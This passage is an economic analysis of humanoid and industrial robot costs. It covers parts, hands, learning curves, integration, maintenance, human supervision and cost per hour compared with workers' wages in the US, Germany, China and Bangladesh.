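| Actuators in the body | $4,000 | $1,265 |
| Hands | $1,400 | $333 |
| Everything else | About $5,600 | About $2,300 |
| Total | $11,000 | $3,900 |

"Everything else" includes the frame, sensors, computing, battery, wiring and other moving parts. None of these categories costs more than $1,950 in the advanced robot. The totals leave out assembly, overheads and profit, so they are well below the prices Roland Berger expects customers to pay.

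Actuators seem to have the most room to get cheaper. Roland Berger reports that their cost is falling by up to 50%, but estimates that the most critical parts still need to become 50 to 90% cheaper for wide commercial use. Makers are moving to flatter motors and simpler gearboxes, which Roland Berger expects to mature in another one to three years. Bearings and the sensors that track a joint's position are already mature, so their prices probably have less room to fall.

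Unitree cut the cost of its actuators by designing and making them itself. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, built a four-legged robot with low-cost electric motors as a master's student, and the company still uses electric motors throughout. Each joint's motor, gearbox, electronics and cooling now share a single housing. The company's finance chief credited the lower unit costs to cheaper production and purchasing, according to Zheng (2026) in *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*.

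Cheaper raw materials don't seem to explain much of the saving. Unitree says the market prices of its main materials were broadly stable from 2023 to 2025. Mechanical parts, such as machined and cast metal, made up about half of its purchases in 2025, up from 40% in 2023. The share spent on electronic components fell from 32% to 22%, partly because newer designs needed fewer of them and partly because the company had stocked up in 2022.

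Batteries and cameras benefit from much larger industries. Roland Berger notes that humanoid makers can use car battery technology directly and that camera hardware is mature. But today's humanoids run for only two to eight hours on a charge, and the industry's target for 2028 is 16 hours. A maker could put any savings on batteries toward a longer running time, which would make the robot more useful but no cheaper.

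Current chips can run AI models on the robot itself, but they drain the battery and produce heat in a tight space. Lighter materials can help the battery last longer, but they cost more. PEEK, a strong plastic that some makers use to save weight, costs five to ten times as much as ordinary industrial plastics.

Prices will also depend on where a maker can buy parts. American restrictions could bar Chinese suppliers of 13 critical components, and Roland Berger estimates that such rules and export controls make critical components two to three times as expensive. Unitree's costs may therefore be a poor guide to an American manufacturer's.

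### Hands

A two-finger gripper can work with only one motor, because its fingers just open and close. This simple motion is often enough for boxes and other regular objects. Dexterous manipulation, which means handling objects with fine control of grip, force and position, usually takes more joints. For example, a hand may have to hold a screwdriver while turning it, or pick up a key and shift it into the right position.

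Each joint that moves independently needs its own actuator. Two hands with 16 motors each would add 32 motors to a robot, about as many as the rest of its body contains. The hand motors also have to be small, which limits their strength, and the robot's controller has to coordinate all of them.

Designers can put the motors in the hand or in the forearm. Motors next to the joints are simpler to control, but they make the hand bulky and leave little room for powerful motors. Motors in the forearm can be larger and can pull the fingers with cables called tendons, much as a person's forearm muscles do. This allows slim, strong fingers, but the cables can stretch and wear, and they are hard to route through a moving wrist.

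Using one motor to move several joints makes a hand cheaper and leaves fewer parts to fail, so Roland Berger lists reducing the number of motors among the main challenges for hand makers. The fingers of these "underactuated" hands adapt to an object's shape as they close around it, without separate control of each joint. Such hands can grasp many things, but they are less suited to moving an object within the hand.

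Touch sensors add to the cost of a robot hand. Roland Berger estimates that a hand needs more than 100 of them to match human touch. A robot can use them to detect that a glass is slipping before it falls, or that a plug has met resistance. Each sensor needs space, a connection and processing, and the skin over it has to survive repeated contact. Roland Berger describes electronic skin as still developing, while cameras are ready for mass use.

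Prices for research hands have fallen sharply at the low end. In *LEAP Hand*, Shaw, Agarwal and Pathak (2023) presented a 16-motor hand that a laboratory could build from readily available parts for about $2,000. They put its cost at one-eighth that of the Allegro Hand, a commercial research hand, which implies about $16,000 for the Allegro. This comparison slightly overstates the difference, because the LEAP figure covers parts that the user assembles, while the Allegro figure is a selling price.

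Industrial hands may not be as cheap as research hands, because a factory needs a hand that keeps working through a shift, while a laboratory can replace a broken finger between experiments. According to Roland Berger, advanced hands currently last less than a year in volume use. For the study's forecast of $1,400 for an advanced robot's hands to come true, makers would have to improve strength, touch and durability while cutting the price.

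Hands also account for much of the cost gap between entry-level and advanced humanoids. In Roland Berger's model, the advanced robot's parts cost 2.8 times as much as the entry-level robot's, but its hands cost 4.2 times as much. Walking robots could therefore become cheap well before robots that can do a plumber's or mechanic's handwork.

### The learning curve

Products often become cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. A learning curve describes this as a fixed percentage fall in cost each time cumulative output doubles. Cumulative output means all the units made so far, rather than the number made in a year. The engineer Theodore Wright described the pattern in 1936 for aircraft. As a formula:

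cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)ⁿ

Suppose a robot costs $50,000 after a company has made 10,000 of them, and the learning rate is 20%. The cost falls to $40,000 at 20,000 robots, $32,000 at 40,000 and $25,600 at 80,000. The first doubling takes 10,000 more robots, and the third takes 40,000.

New kinds of robots can get cheaper faster than industrial arms partly because their cumulative output doubles more often. A company that has made a few hundred humanoids can double its total several times in a year. Manufacturers have been making arms for decades, so each doubling takes much longer. If cumulative output doubled about every seven years, even a learning rate of 20% would lower prices by only 3% a year.

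Based on Unitree's figures, the average cost of its four-legged robots fell by roughly 17% each time cumulative sales doubled. Counting from 2022, cumulative sales rose from about 5,500 at the end of 2023 to 35,700 at the end of 2025, or 2.7 doublings, while the average cost fell by 39%. The decline per doubling was about 24% in 2024 and 11% in 2025. Changes in the mix of models could explain some of this.

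The estimate for humanoids depends on which robots are counted. Unitree's cumulative humanoid sales rose from 417 to 5,632 during 2025, and the average cost fell by 23%, or 7% for each doubling of cumulative sales. But Unitree says its humanoids share some parts with its four-legged robots, so it had already learned to make those parts more cheaply. If both kinds of robot are counted, the same fall in cost is about 15% per doubling.

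The difference between these rates grows with output. A thousandfold increase in cumulative output is about ten doublings, which would cut the cost by about half at 7% per doubling, 80% at 15%, and almost 90% at 20%. One company's results over a year or two are not enough to establish which rate will hold, especially as the mix of models was changing.

A learning curve can also flatten when a company has used up the easiest savings. Parts and materials made up 82% of Unitree's production costs in 2025, up from 73% in 2023. Labour made up only 8%, even though the company assembled its robots mostly by hand. Unitree plans to automate more of its assembly, but eliminating all that labour would cut production costs by less than a tenth. Larger savings would have to come from simpler designs and cheaper parts.

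### Forecasts for 2035

In 2026, Roland Berger projected that an advanced humanoid would sell for $20,000 to $30,000 in 2035, including the cost of training its AI, and an entry-level one for $8,000 to $10,000. It modelled parts costs for an optimistic scenario in which manufacturers sell about 30 million humanoids in 2035.

The entry-level forecast looks cautious, since Unitree already lists the R1 Air at about $4,300, though Roland Berger may have a larger or more capable robot in mind. Roland Berger's parts forecast also looks cautious. If materials make up 82% of the cost of Unitree's humanoids, as they do for the company as a whole, the average humanoid Unitree sold in 2025 contained about $7,300 of parts. That figure would have to fall by about 6% a year to reach the forecast $3,900 by 2035.

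The forecast for advanced robots is much harder to judge because today's prices vary so widely. To reach $25,000 in 2035, prices would have to fall about 2% a year from $30,000, the bottom of Yicai's range for foreign humanoids, but 17% a year from $130,000. The cheaper robot is the right starting point only if it can do the same work, which depends largely on its hands.

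## What does it cost to install, supervise and repair a robot?

A robot arm usually accounts for a third or less of the cost of putting it to work in a factory. Most of the rest goes on integration, which is the engineering, tooling, safety work and programming needed for a particular site. The owner then pays for spare parts, repairs and the people who step in when the robot gets stuck. Upkeep could be especially expensive for humanoids, because advanced robot hands currently last less than a year in heavy use.

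### What integration includes

A newly delivered robot arm needs a gripper or tool, a fixture to hold each part in position, a connection to the machines around it, and a program before it can do anything useful. For *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020), Sanneman, Fourie and Shah interviewed robot makers, manufacturers and research institutes in Germany, France and Italy. In the simplest case they describe, engineers install one arm on a production line and program it to respond to a signal, such as a sensor detecting a part. Welding car bodies is harder because several robots must work together on one large object. Many manufacturers hire specialist companies, called integrators, to design the robot's work area, or "cell", which often includes a safety cage.

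Integration generally costs four to five times as much as the robot itself, according to Shah, an MIT roboticist cited by Brown in *How smaller firms can harness the potential of collaborative robots*. In *Time and Money*, a manager at the robot maker Yaskawa Motoman gave a similar rule of thumb of four to six times the robot's price. He put a small arm at $20,000 to $25,000, which makes the total with integration $100,000 to $175,000.

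*Industrial Robot Integration*, an engineering company's guide, gives a lower ratio. It puts the arm and its controller at 25 to 35% of the cost of a cell, so everything else costs about two to three times as much. But the arms in the guide cost $35,000 to $90,000, so the full cells are no cheaper. The ratio also rises when arms get cheaper, even if integration costs stay the same.

Cheaper robot arms save buyers less than they might expect. If an arm costs $22,500 and integration costs five times as much, the total is $135,000. Halving the price of the arm would cut the total by about 8%.

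Firms may also have to pay for integration more than once. Sanneman and colleagues found that even a small change to a production line can mean calling the integrators back to redesign the cell. Robots from different makers use different programming languages and communication protocols, so engineers can't easily apply what they learn on one robot to another. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) reports that the industry still lacks common standards for integration.

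A factory can avoid some of this work by buying a standard cell. Yaskawa sells a ready-made welding cell that a factory can start using in days rather than weeks. A standard design works because many factories need similar welds, but a small manufacturer with an unusual part may not find a suitable cell.

### Why small factories have so few robots

MIT professor Suzanne Berger led a team that visited 34 manufacturers with 500 or fewer employees in Ohio, Massachusetts and Arizona. The team included a roboticist because they expected to find robots. According to Cyprus Mail's *The robot apocalypse is hard to find* (2021), only one company had bought many robots in the previous five years, with money from a Japanese multinational that had acquired it. The researchers found just one recently bought robot in all the other Ohio plants. Most of the machines they saw dated from before the 1990s,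 though many had newer computer controls.

*The Puzzle of the Missing Robots* (Berger and Armstrong, MIT IPC, 2022) contrasts the situation in small and medium-sized plants with popular fears of mass displacement. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026) cites it as evidence that deployment costs and integration time are major barriers compared with the price of hardware.

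Gent Machine, a 55-person company in Cleveland, made battery-pack fasteners for Tesla for about eight years. Robots could have done the assembly, and the company twice considered automating it, but Tesla never committed to buying for long enough to justify the cost. Tesla ended the arrangement in 2021. Gent had also bought a $1.6 million cutting machine for the work, which reduced the time per part from 38 seconds to 7, and after Tesla left it found another part to make on the machine. A gripper, fixture and program designed for one fastener would probably have been harder to reuse.

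Small firms may want an investment to pay for itself in three to six months, according to the head of a factory software company quoted in Cyprus Mail. A $135,000 robot cell that replaced one worker at $24 an hour would save about $48,000 a year, so it would take almost three years to pay for itself, even without upkeep.

More lending would not always solve this. In testimony submitted to a congressional subcommittee in April, the economist Helper (2026) argued that people often mistake uncertain demand for a lack of capital. She also noted that most small manufacturers have no dedicated technical staff to choose and install a robot, and that one failed project can threaten the whole company.

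US Census Bureau data show that larger businesses are much more likely to use robots. Among firms that said robots were applicable to their business, about one in five of those with fewer than five employees used them, compared with about four in five of the very largest, according to *The Robots Nobody Bought*, a blog analysis from The Body Problem. The gap was much smaller for specialised software, which roughly four in five of the smallest firms and nine in ten of the largest used. A separate count of factories found robots in 1.6% of plants with five or fewer workers and 41% of plants with at least a thousand.

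*The Body Problem* attributes this gap to integration costs, which a large plant can spread over many more parts. The data are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it, because large plants also tend to make more identical parts, which are easier for robots to handle.

### Has AI made integration cheaper?

AI could reduce integration costs by letting robots learn from demonstrations or find a misplaced part without a custom fixture. So far, the evidence is strongest for savings in programming. The robot company Almond needed four days to adapt a general model to smoothing metal spacers, and a more specialised method has worked even faster.

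In *Models Matter*, Voigt and Haddadin (2026) taught robot arms to insert plugs, keys and connectors with clearances of less than a millimetre. The arms learned each of 22 tasks in under an hour and then succeeded every time. They also tested the method on four industrial assembly jobs, such as building control cabinets. Setting up each job took between 15 minutes and two days. The longest job had 23 steps, and the robot learned each step in 5 to 30 minutes.

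Voigt and Haddadin achieved this by building knowledge of forces and contact into the software. More general learning methods, with less of this knowledge built in, succeeded at most 46% of the time. The robot also needed to know where each part should go, which a person could teach it with a single demonstration. Faster set-up may therefore come from specialised engineering as well as bigger AI models, but neither removes the need for safety work.

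How fast set-up needs to be depends on the size of the order. *Automating Manual Tasks through Intuitive Robot Programming and Cognitive Robotics* (2026) requires set-up to take much less time than doing the work by hand, even for small batches. If a worker can finish a batch in 16 hours, a robot that takes 16 hours to set up saves no labour unless the order repeats.

Formic, which deploys robots in factories, reports a larger saving. Its chief executive told Helper that it had cut the cost of deployment by about 60%. He said most of this came from experience at more than 100 facilities, which helped Formic design a cheaper and more capable robot of its own. The company also trained AI models on records of how robots failed and how people recovered them, but most of the saving did not come from AI.

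Cobots, which are robots designed to work safely near people, have not ended the need for integrators. They were supposed to be simple enough for factories to set up themselves. In *Report finds that while 500k+ robots were installed last year*, Stieler (April 2026) calls this a myth because even simple robots need risk assessments, extra equipment and knowledge of the particular process. Stieler's consultancy compiles data on integrators, so it has some interest in presenting them as important, but Sanneman and colleagues also found that cobots could be hard to program and too slow or weak for some jobs.

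Software can reduce only part of the cost of a robot cell. If the arm accounts for 30% of that cost and the gripper or tool for 15%, halving everything else with AI would make the cell about 28% cheaper. Even this may be optimistic, because the remaining cost includes cages and fixtures as well as engineers' time.

AI may save more when many robots share the same training. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends dividing one-time costs among all the robots and tasks that reuse a trained model. Training that costs $50,000 would add only $500 per robot if 100 robots shared it. This favours suppliers with many customers. Skild AI, which develops general robot models, had more than 60 paying customers ten months after its first commercial deployment, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026).

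Simulation can also help firms avoid expensive mistakes. In *A Deployment Case Study in Robotic Apparel Automation* (2026), engineers used digital models of a clothing factory to compare how much integration different sewing processes would need. They then tested robots on a line beside the main one, so failures wouldn't stop production. The robots succeeded in 90% of trials, which is encouraging for work with fabric, but a person would have to deal with the other 10%.

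### Wear and spare parts

Wear makes a robot less accurate before it stops the robot from working. As gears wear, a joint develops slack and no longer stops in exactly the same place. Tendons stretch and eventually snap, and the soft skin on a fingertip tears or loses its grip. A robot that moves boxes can tolerate more wear than one that inserts connectors.

*Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026) gives the example of a $90,000 industrial robot that works 2,000 hours a year for five years. The hardware costs $9 an hour. Maintenance and all other expenses add nearly $3 an hour, or nearly $6,000 a year, bringing the total close to $12 an hour. The example is only an illustration, and a robot with delicate hands could cost far more to maintain.

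Suppose a humanoid needs a new pair of hands every year and each hand costs $16,000, the price implied earlier for a commercial research hand. Over 2,000 working hours, the hands alone would cost $16 an hour. If a pair cost $1,400, as Roland Berger expects for advanced humanoids in 2035, the hourly cost would fall to 70 cents. Replaceable fingers and skins could also reduce the cost, since the owner wouldn't have to discard a whole hand when one part failed.

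Batteries are probably a smaller expense. A $1,000 battery that lasts for 1,000 charges and runs the robot for four hours per charge would cost 25 cents per hour of work. Short running times can cost more than the battery, because the robot has to stop to recharge or someone has to change the battery. The Robot Report lists a 16-hour operating time for Digit v4, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics. That is at least twice as long as Roland Berger's range for current humanoids, but the 16 hours may include breaks for charging.

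A robot's useful life also affects its annual cost. *CostNav* (2025), a test of robot navigation that measures economic costs, reproduces accounts from a robot company that writes off its robots over two years and its office equipment over three to five. A $30,000 robot costs $15,000 a year if it lasts two years, but $6,000 a year if it lasts five. A company may choose a short life because it expects better models soon, so the robots may physically last longer than two years.

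According to Minevich, Agility expects its next robot to cost roughly $400,000 over five years, or $80,000 a year. If the robot lasted only two years and the total stayed the same, the annual cost would be $200,000. The real increase would be smaller, because some of the spending would end when the robot stopped working.

Buyers can pass some of the risk to the supplier. A service contract can replace unpredictable repair bills with a regular fee. Minevich recommends going further and selling completed work instead of robots, so that the supplier loses money when a robot breaks down. But the price may not reflect the cost of upkeep if the supplier is running at a loss. Agility had $1.8 million in net sales in 2025 (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*), and Minevich puts its operating loss at $140.2 million, though developing new robots presumably accounts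 for much of that loss.

### How breakdowns affect availability

Availability is the share of scheduled time in which a robot is able to work. It depends on how often the robot fails and how long each repair takes:

availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + mean repair time)

A robot that runs for 200 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair has an availability of 200 ÷ 210, or about 95%. Repair time has to include waiting for a technician or a part. If the technician takes two days to arrive, the robot is out of use for 58 hours and its availability falls to 78%. If staff can swap in a spare robot within an hour, the firm loses only about 0.5% of scheduled time, but it has to buy the spare.

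The cost of a breakdown also depends on the work schedule. A firm that uses a robot for one shift a day may be able to repair it overnight without losing production. A robot that works around the clock has no idle hours for repairs, so the long hours that make it economical also make each breakdown more expensive.

Complex robots have more parts that can fail. Suppose a humanoid has 30 actuators in its body, each fails once every 30,000 hours on average, and any failure stops the robot. It would then break down about once every 1,000 hours. Adding two hands with 16 equally reliable motors each would reduce this to about 480 hours. The hand motors may well be less reliable, because they are small and take frequent knocks.

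There is little public data on how often humanoid robots break down. The Robot Report says Agility's Digit robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours across nine customer sites. That is about what six and a half robots would work in five years at one shift a day, but a failure rate can't be calculated without the number of breakdowns. Robotics Press' *Agility Robotics*, an anonymous analysis written before the company's share filing, noted a lack of independently verified figures on Digit's uptime and time between failures. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* says Figure 02 worked ten-hour shifts at BMW, but the length of a shift doesn't show how much of it the robot spent working.

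Task success rates don't measure mechanical reliability, and DYNA's 24-hour napkin-folding run was too short to test it. A robot that broke down every 200 hours on average would usually finish a run of that length without a breakdown.

### How much human help robots need

Robots often stop without breaking down, for instance because they have dropped an item or can't identify one. Someone then has to help, either on site or by controlling the robot remotely. If each robot needs two minutes of help after every 20 minutes of work, it takes up two of every 22 minutes of an attendant's time. One attendant can therefore serve about ten robots, and the theoretical limit is 11.

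In practice, several robots will sometimes need help at once. A standard queueing model, in which calls and help times vary at random, gives these results:

| Arrangement | Average share of robots working | Attendant cost per robot-hour worked, at $24 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One attendant for 5 robots | 87% | $5.50 |
| One attendant for 10 robots | 79% | $3.06 |
| Two attendants sharing 20 robots | 83% | $2.90 |

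If robots never had to wait for an attendant, 91% of them would be working. Larger groups do better because one attendant can respond while another is busy. Remote operators have this advantage because they can share robots at many sites.

A small improvement in reliability can greatly reduce the need for attendants. Suppose a robot picks 500 items an hour and each failure takes an attendant two minutes to fix. With a 99% success rate, the robot needs help after every 12 minutes of picking, so one attendant can serve at most seven robots. At 99.9%, it needs help after every two hours, and the limit rises to 61. Both limits assume the attendant does nothing else and can reach each robot immediately.

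Amazon operates more than a million robots, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*. If a million robots each needed two minutes of human help a day, the work would fill eight-hour shifts for about 4,200 people. Most of Amazon's robots may need less, but even occasional help adds up to many jobs across a fleet that large.

Remote operators can choose an object for the robot or steer it around an obstacle. They can't easily free a jammed gripper, lift a fallen humanoid or replace a torn fingertip, so a site may still need its own staff. Having one operator per robot saves no labour, but it could still make sense in a dangerous place, or if the operator lives where wages are much lower.

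The cost of human help may fall as a robot learns. Formic's models improved by training on human recoveries, so some early spending on operators also improves the software. But changes at the site can make the robot need help again. Minevich warns that if a robot needs an engineer whenever its surroundings change, the firm is paying for a continuing integration project.

### Who repairs the robots?

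Large factories can keep their own maintenance staff, but smaller ones often depend on outside specialists. In *Integrators and Robot Adoption*, Békés, Bonfiglioli and colleagues used records of transactions between Hungarian firms and found that most firms adopting robots did so through integrators, and that small and medium-sized firms benefited significantly. In Stieler's international data, 54% of the integrators and other robot suppliers with known staff numbers employed fewer than 50 people. A factory that relies on a small supplier may have to wait if several customers need help at once.

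A shortage of skilled staff can slow the adoption of robots even when they become easier to use. A trade association manager told Cyprus Mail in 2021 that software was making robots easier to program but that there weren't nearly enough people to do the work. Helper points to Germany, where apprenticeships combine general principles with practical experience and help small firms find workers who can run robots.

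Firms that want production workers to program and repair robots may also have to pay them more. Helper notes that a quarter of American production workers earned less than $18 an hour in 2024, and argues that many manufacturers' complaints about missing workers reflect low wages. If a technician costs an employer $60 an hour, ten hours of labour after every 200 hours of operation would add $3 to each hour the robot works, before parts. If the repair took only two of those ten hours and the rest were spent waiting for the technician, the labour would add 60 cents.

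Robots are not yet ready to take over most of this work. Anthropic found that current robots can do little general repair work, even in highly controlled settings. Repairing a robot is difficult for the same reasons as other repairs, since it can mean finding an intermittent fault, reaching into a tight space and reconnecting flexible cables. Makers could simplify some of it by designing batteries, grippers and fingers that a machine can swap at a fixed station. AI could also help find the fault sooner and tell a less experienced technician which part to replace, but the technician would still have to do the repair by hand.

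## What does an hour of robot work cost next to an hour of human work?

On plausible current figures, a robot working long hours costs about as much as an American warehouse worker for each hour's worth of human work it does, and far more than a factory worker in China or Bangladesh. If the robot works only a single shift, that cost about doubles.

### The full cost formula

The costs of buying, installing, supervising and repairing a robot combine into one formula:

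cost per human-equivalent hour = (capital charge + maintenance + energy + supervision) ÷ (hours run × speed × acceptable share)

The costs and hours are yearly totals. The hours run exclude time the robot spends broken down, charging or waiting for help. Speed is relative to a person's, and the acceptable share is the share of the robot's work that is good enough to use.

The capital charge is the equal yearly payment that would pay off the robot and its installation, with interest, by the end of the robot's life. For a price P, an interest rate r and a life of n years:

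capital charge = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Suppose a robot and its installation cost $100,000, the robot lasts five years, and the interest rate is 8%. The capital charge, which covers the purchase and interest, is $25,046 a year. Maintenance adds $6,000, energy $500 and supervision $15,000, for a total of $46,546 a year. If the robot runs for 5,000 hours a year, or about 20 hours a day on weekdays, each running hour costs $9.31. The capital charge accounts for $5.01 of this, supervision for $3.00, maintenance for $1.20 and energy for 10 cents.

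If all the robot's work is acceptable and the robot works at 40% of a person's speed, the work a person does in an hour costs $23 by robot. At 25% of a person's speed, the same work costs $37.

On a single shift of 2,000 hours a year, energy and supervision costs fall in proportion to the hours, but the owner still has to pay off the robot. If maintenance also stays at $6,000, each hour of operation costs $18.62. At 40% of human speed, the robot costs about $47 to do the work a person does in an hour.

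### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time, starting from the case of 5,000 hours at 40% of human speed.

| Change | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| None | $23 |
| Speed doubles to 80% of a person's | $12 |
| No supervision | $16 |
| Robot and installation cost half as much | $17 |
| Electricity is free | $23 |
| Interest rate rises to 15% | $26 |
| Maintenance doubles | $26 |
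| One-tenth of the work is unacceptable | $26 |
| Robot lasts two years instead of five | $39 |
| Robot works one shift | $47 |
| Each robot needs its own attendant, at $24 an hour | $76 |

Speed matters so much because a slower robot incurs every other cost for longer. A robot at 40% of human speed needs two and a half hours to do an hour's work, so it uses two and a half hours of supervision, wear and loan payments. Halving the purchase price reduces only the loan payments. The price matters more to a firm that runs one shift, because halving it would save about $16 per human-equivalent hour instead of $6.

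A robot's speed can also increase a lot after a firm installs it. 虎嗅网's *一台人形机器人，到底要工作多久才能回本？* (2026), a Chinese analysis of humanoid costs, describes a logistics robot from the company 星动纪元 that handled about 100 items an hour at first. After six months of adjustment it handled 1,200, the rate of a skilled worker. At $9.31 per running hour, the increase would cut the cost of a human-equivalent hour from $112 to $9.31. The engineers' time over those six months also cost money, but the company has not published how much.

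Humanoids may struggle to work 5,000 hours a year. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* argues that their batteries leave them idle too long to match human productivity. It suggests battery packs that staff can swap in minutes or fast charging during planned breaks. A robot arm plugged into the wall avoids this problem, but it still needs enough work to fill the extra hours. A warehouse that receives goods only during the day may have nothing for a robot to unload at night.

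The $26 figure for a robot that fails one time in ten excludes the cost of ruined goods and of any labour, beyond normal supervision, to fix the failures.

### What workers cost

The cost of an hour of robot work should be compared with what an employer pays for an hour of human work, which is more than the worker's wage. American hand labourers and material movers earned a median of $18.38 an hour in May 2025, according to official figures cited in Sankar's *The $8,500 Question* (2026), an investment firm's analysis of Agility's share filing. Payroll taxes and benefits, or a staffing agency's fee, bring the employer's cost to $24 to $28 an hour.

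For other American occupations, the table adds a similar mark-up of 40% to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' median wages for May 2024. The German figure is Eurostat's average labour cost for 2024, which includes office workers and so probably overstates the cost of manual work. The Chinese figure comes from average pay in urban private firms in 2024, about 69,500 yuan a year, divided by 2,500 hours. For Bangladesh, the table uses the minimum wage for garment workers, which the government set at 12,500 taka a month in 2023. The last column gives the speed at which a robot costing $9.31 per running hour would match the worker's cost for the same work, if all the robot's work were acceptable.

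| Worker | Wage per hour | Approximate cost to employer | Speed the robot needs, relative to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| US warehouse labourer | $18.38 | $26 | 36% |
| US factory assembler | $20.95 | $29 | 32% |
| US janitor or cleaner | $17.27 | $24 | 39% |
| US home health or personal care aide | $16.78 | $23 | 40% |
| US general maintenance and repair worker | $23.38 | $33 | 28% |
| Germany, all workers | – | $47 | 20% |
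| China, urban private firms | $4 | Over $4 | Up to 230% |
| Bangladesh, garment minimum | $0.50 | Over $0.50 | Up to 1,900% |

Repair workers cost the most of the five US groups, so a robot could work more slowly there than in the other groups and still compete on cost. But robots can do very little general repair work at any speed. Care aides are among the cheapest, and their work is spread across many homes, so it would be hard to keep a robot busy for 5,000 hours a year.

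The figures for China and Bangladesh overstate the cost of supervising robots, because attendants are cheaper there too. With a Chinese attendant at $4 an hour, supervision would cost about 50 cents per running hour instead of $3. The total would be $6.81 per running hour, still more than an hour of the worker's time. If the robot and its installation also cost half as much, a running hour would cost $4.30, and a robot slightly faster than a person would do the same work for less.

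Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that a robot called the G2 threaded holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. It also reports that Aitu, a company that tests robots for handling fabric in garment factories, estimates its robot could pay for itself in about 18 months. If the robot replaced one worker on each of two shifts, at about $10,000 a year each, it could cost no more than about $30,000 to meet that estimate, and less once upkeep is included. The speed and payback figures come from the companies, and each robot does only a narrow part of the production process.

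In Bangladesh, the case for robots is far weaker. Even with free supervision, the robot in the example costs $6.31 per running hour, more than 12 times the minimum wage.

### A measured case: assembly for German manufacturers

Most published estimates assume the robot's speed, but Voigt and Haddadin measured it on the four industrial assembly and testing jobs they taught a robot arm. They also timed skilled workers on the same jobs and checked the results against a standard system for estimating how long hand movements take.

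| Job | Robot | Person | Robot's speed relative to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling a bottle gripper | 4 min 20 s | 1 min 5 s | 25% |
| Assembling a bus module (an electronic part) | 1 min 15 s | 20 s | 27% |
| Assembling control cabinet modules | 5 min 50 s | 1 min 20 s | 23% |
| Testing a hydraulic coupling | 15 s | 5 s | 33% |

The robot was slow but accurate. It completed 50 full runs of each assembly job and 100 of the testing job. Only one type of step failed, and it failed once. The times include automatic retries.

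Voigt and Haddadin put the cost of the system at about $60,000. The arm, gripper and controller cost $30,000, and mounting hardware, safety documents and consumables brought this to $40,000. They allowed another $20,000 for engineers' time, tools and contingencies. Spread over 20,000 running hours, that is $3 an hour. At 25% of human speed, the robot needs four hours to do what a person does in one, so an hour's worth of human work costs $12. Electricity would add $800 over the robot's life.

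By their estimate, $12 is below the wage of assembly workers in every high-wage country they examined, and below the minimum wage in Germany and Switzerland. In China and Mexico, people are still slightly cheaper.

The $12 leaves out interest, repairs and supervision. If the 20,000 hours were spread over five years, 8% interest would raise the cost to about $15. One attendant for every ten robots would add $3 per running hour, or $12 for each hour of human work, because the robot takes four hours to do what a person does in one. The total of $27 would still be less than the roughly $29 an hour that an American assembler costs, but repairs could easily use up the difference. Because this system catches its own errors, it might need less supervision than one attendant for every ten robots.

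The reliability figures also come from short tests. Fifty runs of the gripper job take less than four hours, and a robot that failed in 5% of runs would have about an 8% chance of completing 50 without a failure. The set-up made the job easier for the robot because fixtures held every part in a known position, and a person or another machine would have to put the parts there.

Voigt and Haddadin also project that two arms running around the clock would produce 150 to 200% of what one person makes in an eight-hour shift. They tested a single arm and scaled up the result to two arms running continuously.

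### What Digit costs to buy or rent

Agility has published the most detailed prices for a humanoid, in the filing for its planned stock market listing. They apply to Digit v5, its next model. According to Crowe, a customer can buy one for about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Renting one costs about $8,500 a month, including software and maintenance, plus $25,000 for deployment. Over five years, buying costs about $400,000 and renting costs about $535,000.

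| Schedule | Hours a year | Cost per running hour, bought | Cost per running hour, rented |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shift | 2,000 | $40.00 | $53.50 |
| Two shifts | 4,000 | $20.00 | $26.75 |
| 120 hours a week | 6,240 | $12.82 | $17.15 |

These figures leave out energy, supervision and interest. Borrowing $220,000 at 8% would add about $11,000 a year to the cost of buying, which explains part of the gap between the two columns. With a rental, Agility also bears the risk that the robot wears out early.

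The rent is the same however much the robot works, so the customer bears the risk of quiet months. Sankar calculates that a rented Digit matches the cost of a warehouse worker at 300 to 350 hours a month, or about two shifts each working day. Minevich puts the threshold for a purchased Digit at more than 2,700 hours a year, using Agility's own figure of $30 an hour for a worker. At $26 an hour, the threshold would be nearly 3,100 hours.

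Both thresholds assume that Digit does as much in an hour as a person. Minevich cites an estimate by the bank JPMorgan that matching one worker currently takes about two humanoids. In that case, a purchased Digit on two shifts would cost $40 for the work a person does in an hour, and even one working 120 hours a week would cost about $26.

Agility's claim that a buyer could recover the purchase price in about 1.1 years relies on the same assumption. 虎嗅网 reports that the calculation is based on Digit working 120 hours a week and replacing $30.50 of human labour each hour, and that it leaves out deployment and upkeep costs. Including those costs would lengthen the payback period to 1.4 years. If Digit also worked at half a person's speed, the payback period would be 3.7 years. At full human speed but on one shift, it would be almost nine years, longer than the five years Agility expects the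 robot to last. On one shift at half speed, the robot would never pay for itself, because its upkeep would cost more than the labour it saved.

Few customers have paid these prices. Sankar found one completed order in the filing with a stated price, which was $1,050,000 for five robots, or $210,000 each. The buyer was an investor in Agility, so an unconnected customer might not have agreed to that price. Agility's 2025 revenue from deployment and related services, which includes any rentals, was about $213,000. Even if all of that had been rent at $8,500 a month, it would have paid for only 25 months of one robot's work.

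GeekWire reports that an undisclosed customer has signed a much larger rental contract, for 1,000 robots over three years, worth more than $300 million if Agility meets certain milestones. This works out at about $100,000 per robot per year, close to the advertised rent. But the customer also receives warrants (rights to buy Agility's shares) as the robots go into service, so the real price is lower by the value of the warrants.

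Prices for household robot work have also begun to appear, including one for a humanoid cleaner in the headline of Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home for €26 an hour?* (2026). If the robot worked at half a human cleaner's speed, the cleaning a human does in an hour would cost €52.

### Where claims of $2 an hour come from

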